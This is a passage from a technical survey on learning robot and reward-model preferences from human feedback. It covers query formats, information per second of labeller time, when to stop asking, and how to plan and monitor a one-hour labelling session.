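### Saying what the robot should change

For some people, watching dozens of clips is too much work in any format. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a robot should behave while it fetched things in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast it should move, how often it should tell the person what it was doing, and how far away it should stay.

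Each participant watched recorded videos and used three methods in varying order:

- **Questionnaire.** They chose a level for each setting in seven situations. This took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average.
- **Natural language.** They watched the task in phases and said or typed what they thought. This took 6 minutes and 16 seconds, and the comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.
- **Pairwise comparison.** They chose between pairs of configurations. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41.

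Participants reported a lower load with natural language than with pairwise comparison on all six components of the NASA Task Load Index. They also found natural language less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire and felt they had performed better with it, even though it took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher than with the questionnaire, which the researchers attribute to one participant who was exhausted after doing the pairwise comparisons immediately beforehand.

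The pairwise baseline was demanding for users. Each comparison took about 44 seconds, and the 30-minute session lasted nearly five times as long as the natural language one. Selecting pairs by information gain would have reduced the number of comparisons, but Shankar and colleagues believe even that would be too much for these users. The results show that comparing everything is tiring, but not that a single comparison is harder than a single comment.

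Turning a comment into robot behaviour takes several steps.

1. A language model combines the comment with the person's background and the phase of the task. It uses a framework from occupational therapy to work out whether, for instance, the person wants a slower robot because of a physical limitation or because they feel unsafe.
2. It writes a default for each setting, along with exceptions and reasons. One example is to keep a medium distance but a large one when approaching the person's side, because they felt uncomfortable there.
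3. It converts these statements into decision trees made of yes-or-no questions that the robot can follow.
4. The program repeats the process ten times. A different language model checks the trees for structural errors, and the program keeps the set with the fewest.

This method produces a set of rules instead of a reward model, so it can't score a new trajectory. Participants mostly agreed that the rules suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules to be safe and to match what people had asked for. But the researchers did not compare the resulting behaviour with what the other two methods would have produced, partly because nobody finished the pairwise comparisons.

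A comment also covers only what the person thought to mention. A user who has never seen the robot approach from behind may not mention it, whereas a comparison could have brought it up. In Hwang and colleagues' table, a single written instruction led people to prefer the right trajectory more often than 50 ordinary comparisons did, but the weights that ChatGPT inferred from it were much further from the experts' weights than those learned from groups. One practical design is to start with a description and use comparisons to cover what it leaves out, though none of these studies tested that combination.

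### Splitting long texts into claims

Long texts are hard to compare for much the same reason as long trajectories. The labeller has to read both texts, remember what each says and weigh many small differences. Shi and colleagues built DxHF, an interface where people still choose one text but reach that choice differently.

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes an interface in which a language model splits each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about his acting, writing and directing. The interface prints less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The labeller can reorder the claims and return to the full text at any time, then gives an ordinary binary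 preference.

In a test with 160 people recruited online, each person compared five pairs of chatbot answers with DxHF and five with a plain interface. Their choices matched earlier labellers' preferences 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). When the researchers left out choices from people who were completely certain, the gap grew to 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.006). DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average.

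If the program starts by giving both answers equal probability, the 4.7-point improvement roughly doubles the information each choice provides, from about 0.04 bits when choices are right 61.6% of the time to about 0.08 when they are right 66.3% of the time. By this measure, the extra 18 seconds are worthwhile if a plain comparison takes more than about 18 seconds. However, "right" only means agreeing with earlier labellers, who may have been unsure themselves. The study also used only ten pairs of answers, all about everyday subjects.

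A further test with 36 people compared the full interface with one version without the lines and another without the grey shading. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines and 63% without the shading. With about 108 answers for each version, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Many participants liked having complicated answers split into claims but found it distracting for simple ones. One warned that people who read only the claims can miss the overall impression, and the researchers say the interface is not suitable for judging tone, style or coherence. The language model that selects and highlights the claims could also bias the labeller. A designer could similarly divide a long drive into manoeuvres, but the list might hide whether the whole journey felt smooth.

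### Does the easiest format teach the most?

Two of these studies measured how easy people found each format and how much the program learned from it. In both, people rated the simpler format easier, but the program learned more from the richer one on at least one measure.

| Formats compared | People | Easier | Better for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider and weak preference query | 18 and 14, in two studies | Weak preference query | Slider for predicting answers; no significant difference in final behaviour |
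| Groupwise and pairwise screens | 10 | Pairwise | Groupwise, but not significantly |
| Separate claims and whole texts | 160 | Not rated; comments divided | Separate claims |
| Natural language and exhaustive pairwise comparison | 10 | Natural language | Not compared |

In earlier user studies, people found queries chosen by information gain or produced by CRED easier to answer, and the program also learned more from them. Those studies kept the pairwise format and improved the trajectories. A better pair removes guesswork for the labeller, which also makes the answer more informative, whereas a slider or a group requires an extra judgement. It therefore makes sense to improve the pairs first and to try a richer format only if the program still needs too many answers.

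The groupwise study is too small to show how much a richer format helps. If groupwise comparison produces the better policy for seven people in ten, a study would need about 66 people to have a 90% chance of detecting this, according to the formula Lee used for judgements of AI models. The ease ratings may also change with practice. The slider participants answered only ten queries with each method, and a format that feels awkward after ten queries may feel natural after a hundred or tiring after a thousand.

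## Planning a labelling session around the labeller's time

Richer formats can provide more information per query, but each query takes longer to answer. A designer who has booked a labeller for an hour therefore has to compare formats by how much information they provide per minute.

### Information rate

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, divide a query's expected information by its expected cost:

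$$R = \frac{I}{E[\text{cost}]}.$$

Dividing the information a query provides by the time it takes to answer gives its *information rate* in bits per second. Suppose a pair of clips provides 0.4 bits in 7 seconds, and a choice among four clips provides 0.7 bits in 16 seconds. The choice among four provides more information per query, but its rate is lower (0.044 bits per second compared with 0.057), so the program would learn more from an hour of pairs.

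The researchers tested the idea on words. Their program learned to sort words into those with a positive connotation, such as "healthy", and those with a negative one, such as "scary". It could ask in three ways:

- **Label.** The person says whether one word is positive or negative.
- **Pick.** The person picks the most positive word from a list, or the most negative one, and labels it.
- **Rank.** The person puts a list in order and marks where the positive words end.

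To find out how long the answers take, the researchers recruited 101 people online. Each answered 20 picking queries and 20 ranking queries, with lists of two to eight words. For a list of $n$ words, the average times in seconds were close to

$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63\,n, \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41\,n.$$

An extra word therefore adds about 0.6 seconds to picking and 4.4 seconds to ranking.

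The number of queries needed comes from simulations that drew the labellers' answers from existing human ratings of the words. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Format | Seconds per query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

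Ranking needs the fewest queries, less than half as many as picking, but picking takes the least time. Counting only queries would therefore make ranking look more efficient than picking.

The four-minute gap between picking and ranking is too small to rely on. The difference between labelling and the other two formats is more reliable, although nobody timed people labelling single words. The 4.37-second figure is probably an extrapolation, since it equals the average of the two fitted lines at one word. Labelling would be as fast as picking only if a label took less than 2.3 seconds.

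Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also list the most information each format could provide: one bit for a label, three for picking from four words and 4.3 for ranking four. The ranking figure does not match their own formula, $\log_2\left((n+1)!\right)$. Four words have 24 possible orders, and the boundary can go in five places, which makes 120 possible answers, or 6.9 bits. The corrected figure fits the simulations well, since one ranking replaced about 6.9 labels. It also raises the highest possible rate for ranking from 0.25 bits per second, hardly better than the 0.23 for labelling, to 0.40, close to the 0.46 for picking.

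The best list length depends on the format. For picking, the predicted rate was highest with three words, because the extra information from longer lists didn't make up for the extra time. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, and ranking beat picking at every length. That contradicts the totals in the table, perhaps because the prediction uses estimated information instead of the number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy. Nobody in the timing study ranked more than eight words, so the result for ten is also an extrapolation.

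Ranking also left fewer people with usable answers. The researchers included five check queries per format with obvious answers, such as "happy" and "sad", and dropped anyone who got one wrong. This left 83 of the 101 people for picking and 63 for ranking. If a designer pays all 101 people but uses only the answers of those who pass, 51 minutes of usable picking requires 62 minutes of paid time, and 55 minutes of usable ranking requires 88.

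### Clips take longer than words

Clips take longer to take in than words, which people can read at a glance. Suppose that each word were replaced by a 1.5-second clip, the length that Mu and colleagues used, and that people watched the clips one after another. If nothing else changed, labelling would take 128 minutes, picking 98 and ranking 74. Ranking would become the fastest format because it yields the most information per clip watched. But people may have to replay clips to rank them. Ranking would take 93 minutes if they watched every clip twice, and 112 if they watched every clip three times.

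Viewing time matters even more for long material. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web, and had people compare its answers along with the references. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so a labeller could make about six an hour. Taking a few more seconds to say how much better one answer is adds almost nothing to those ten minutes, but it could double the time needed to compare one-second clips.

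### When should the program stop asking?

The information rate helps choose the next query, but it does not show when the labeller can go home. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a rule for this. They give each query $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. The program asks the query with the largest

$$I(Q) - c(Q)$$

and stops when this is negative for every query available.

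The proof shows in three steps that if no single query is worth asking, no series of queries is either.

1. The answers to a series of queries partly repeat each other, so together they provide at most the sum of what each would provide on its own.
2. On its own, no query in the series does better than the best one available, which costs more than it provides.
3. The series as a whole therefore also costs more than it provides.

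If the best query's expected information gain is at least equal to its cost, there is no reason to end the session.

The proof compares only series of queries that the program fixes in advance. In practice, the program chooses each query after seeing the previous answer, and the rule can then end the session too early. Suppose each query costs 0.5 bits. There is a 10% chance that the owner of a walking robot cares which way it leans, and if they do, they are equally likely to prefer forwards or backwards. A query that settles whether they care provides 0.47 bits. A query about the direction provides only 0.1 bits at first, because the answer is meaningless if they don't care. Both provide less than 0.5 bits, so the rule ends the session. But if the program asked first whether the owner cares, and then asked about the direction only if they did, it would gain an average of 0.57 bits at an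 average cost of 0.55. A designer can guard against this by having the program look two queries ahead before it stops.

### Putting seconds and bits on one scale

To subtract answering time from information gain, the designer has to convert seconds into bits, and no fact about labellers determines how many bits a second is worth. The chosen value strongly affects when the program stops asking questions. Suppose the robot arm's user has an ideal speed of around 5 metres per second and takes 7 seconds to answer each question. If a second is worth 0.01 bits, the program stops once it has narrowed the ideal speed to between about 4.4 and 5.6 metres per second. If a second is worth 0.001 bits, it continues until the range is about 4.8 to 5.2.

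Bıyık and colleagues set the cost by simulation. For each of 100 simulated users, they found the point at which the learned reward had almost stopped improving and recorded the cost that would have made the program stop there. They then used the average of these costs for 100 new simulated users, and the program stopped close to the best point on all four tasks. But they needed the true reward to find where learning levelled off, and the resulting cost reflects how quickly the program learns, not how much anyone values their time.

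*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) studies robots that can ask about a preference, ask for a demonstration or get on with the task. For one of the methods it tests, it multiplies the costs by a scale factor to make them comparable with information gain. *Hitting the Target* (2021), a paper on when to stop collecting labels in general, relates the decision to what a label costs and how long the model will be in use, rather than measuring information in bits. A designer can estimate both quantities. For example, a robot that will serve one household for five years justifies more questions than one hired for an afternoon.

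If the session length is fixed, the designer doesn't need to set a penalty for time and can choose queries by information per second until time runs out. This can lead to a different choice from subtracting a time penalty from each query's information. Suppose one query provides 0.2 bits in 5 seconds and another 0.3 bits in 10. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per second, the longer query scores higher (0.20 compared with 0.15). In a fixed hour, the shorter one is better because the labeller can answer twice as many.

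### Easy questions first, close calls later

At the start of a session, the most informative questions also tend to be easy. The program has little data, so it can't predict the answer even when the two behaviours are very different. As it learns, the answers to such questions become predictable, and only closer comparisons are informative. The table shows what happens for the robot arm when the questions are about the two ends of the range that is still possible, using the Bradley-Terry model and the same rewards as before.

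| Ideal speeds still possible (m/s) | Information from the query (bits) | How often the labeller picks the better speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.76 | 93% |
| 3 to 7 | 0.45 | 83% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.19 | 72% |
| 4.9 to 5.1 | under 0.01 | 52% |

A program that chooses questions by information gain therefore moves from easy ones to hard ones without an explicit rule for ordering them. This is consistent with the low number of early errors in the 2019 simulations.

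A demonstration can replace some of the early questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people demonstrate, collecting demonstrations before choosing questions provides at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but the program can use an early one to choose better questions. But demonstrations can be tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, people who guided a robot arm by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, while a separate group who answered comparisons rated it at 3.8.

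Questions chosen late in learning can take no longer to answer than early ones. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues expected their program to choose harder words as it learned, so they timed people on queries from the beginning, middle and end of a simulated run. For lists of the same length, response times did not differ measurably between stages (p = 0.90). Either the late queries were no harder, or people judge words so quickly that difficulty barely affects response time. The drift-diffusion model predicts slower answers when preferences are weaker, but nobody has yet timed early and late comparisons of clips.

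If a designer asks only easy questions, such as comparisons between walking and falling robots, the reward model learns that walking is better but not which walk is best. As training improves the agent, it increasingly has to choose among good walks, and the reward model has learned nothing about how to rank them. This may be part of the reason Mu and colleagues got worse robots when they selected only the clearest pairs.

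Some comparisons are also too close to be worth asking about. Detecting a preference strength of 0.2 takes more than 1,000 answers, and if the program picks the wrong behaviour, the owner loses only 0.2 units of reward. But if a difference matters a lot and is hard to see, like the gap between the gripper and the wine glass, the designer should make it easier to see.

### One hour with the owner of a walking robot

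Suppose a robot's owner has an hour to teach it to walk. No study has tested a complete plan for such a session, so the order and timings in this plan are a matter of judgement.

| Minutes | Activity | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Instructions and practice on obvious pairs | 10 |
| 5–11 | Pilot: 20 pairs and 10 choices among four clips | 30 |
| 11–14 | Break, while the designer chooses the format | |
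| 14–26 | First block: very different walks | 80 |
| 26–29 | Break | |
| 29–41 | Second block: moderate differences | 80 |
| 41–44 | Break | |
| 44–56 | Third block: close calls between good walks | 80 |
| 56–60 | The owner watches the best walk found and comments | |

The plan allows 9 seconds per query in the blocks: 7 for answering, the average in Kadokawa and colleagues' test, and 2 for loading. The total of 240 answers is more than some researchers have asked of one person. For example, each of Taranovic and colleagues' ten labellers compared 100 pairs of clips, 50 for each of two robot arm tasks. But Christiano and colleagues answered 900 queries about shorter clips in less than an hour.

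Cao and colleagues also gave their volunteers a short practice round. A practice round should teach the controls and what to look for, but a designer should be careful about teaching people *how* to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that trained people to follow one of two models of preference. In the first, people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. In the second, they prefer the segment whose behaviour falls less far short of the best possible. Both kinds of training made answers fit the chosen model better, but only training in the second led more often to near-optimal behaviour. Training in the first gave comparatively poor results.

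The designer times both pairs and choices among four in the pilot, then divides the program's estimate of the information from each format by its average time to get a rate in bits per second. With the figures used earlier (0.4 bits for a pair and 0.7 for a choice among four), the choice among four is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 12 seconds. An average of ten timings could easily be off by one second, because individual picking times in the word study typically differed from the fitted line by more than 3 seconds. If the rates are close, pairs are the safer choice, since people tend to find simpler formats easier.

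Of the 80 queries in each block, 8 repeat an earlier pair and 4 compare clips with an obvious winner, such as a steady walk and a fall. Each repeat should come at least 20 queries after the original, with the clips' positions swapped, so that the labeller doesn't just remember the earlier answer.

Showing people their earlier answers and asking them to confirm isn't enough. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which annotators did not notice that researchers had swapped their preferences, and the usual measures of reward model quality did not reveal the resulting errors. Repeating questions is also useful because people's standards can change during a session. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave continuous feedback on game-playing agents, and the same people responded very differently to nearly identical behaviour at different times.

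Some reversals are normal. At a preference strength of 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that someone will give the same answer twice 79% of the time. Over the session's 24 repeats, that means about five reversals, and ten or more would occur less than 2% of the time. At a strength of 1, however, nine would be normal. The designer should therefore compare the number of reversals with the reward model's predictions for the repeated pairs.

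Researchers can compare labellers with each other by giving them the same questions. Nakano and colleagues gave all their labellers the same set of about 100 tasks, which the researchers had also completed. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time.

**Breaks.** Kompatscher and colleagues split each 21-minute session into seven three-minute rounds, but did not compare this with other schedules. The three-minute breaks in the plan are a guess, and a tired labeller should be free to take more. If the program trains a new policy between blocks, as DAPPER does, spreading the blocks over several days may be better.

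### Warning signs

As with ties, the obvious pairs help show whether a change in the answers comes from the labeller or from harder queries. If the owner gets worse at both the obvious pairs and the new ones, the likely cause is fatigue or distraction. The remedies in the table are again mostly based on judgement.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| More ties, only on new pairs | The program is choosing closer pairs | Choose pairs further apart, or stop if the remaining differences don't matter |
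| More ties, even on obvious pairs | The labeller is tired or wants to finish | Take a break, and end the session if it doesn't help |
| Slower answers on new pairs | The pairs are close, involve a trade-off or are hard to see | Offer slower playback, or vary one feature at a time |
| Slower answers on all pairs | Fatigue or interruptions | Take a break and shorten the blocks |
| Answers before the clips could have finished | The labeller is guessing or using a shortcut | Make both clips play once before accepting an answer |
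| More reversals than the model predicts | The labeller's standards have changed, or the model overestimates their consistency | Ask what they are looking for, then lower the assumed consistency |
| Wrong answers on obvious pairs | The labeller misunderstood the task or isn't watching | Explain the task again and repeat the practice round |

A fast answer may still be careful, for example when one clip shows a fall in its first half-second. Fast answers can also help the program learn, as in Li and colleagues' work. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes a method in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the reward. The method clearly outperformed learning from choices alone on benchmarks of preferences between images.

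Labellers are sometimes willing to describe their shortcuts. Nakano and colleagues asked their contractors whether they had found ways to work faster. They also asked whether the task was repetitive, and a significant minority said it was. They paid by the hour instead of by the task, so nobody earned more by rushing.

The designer also has to decide what to do with the answers collected before the problem was noticed. If the owner answers the obvious pair at query 40 correctly but gets the one at query 60 wrong, the trouble may have started anywhere in between. The safest course is to leave those 20 answers out of the training data and ask the owner about some of the same pairs again after a break.
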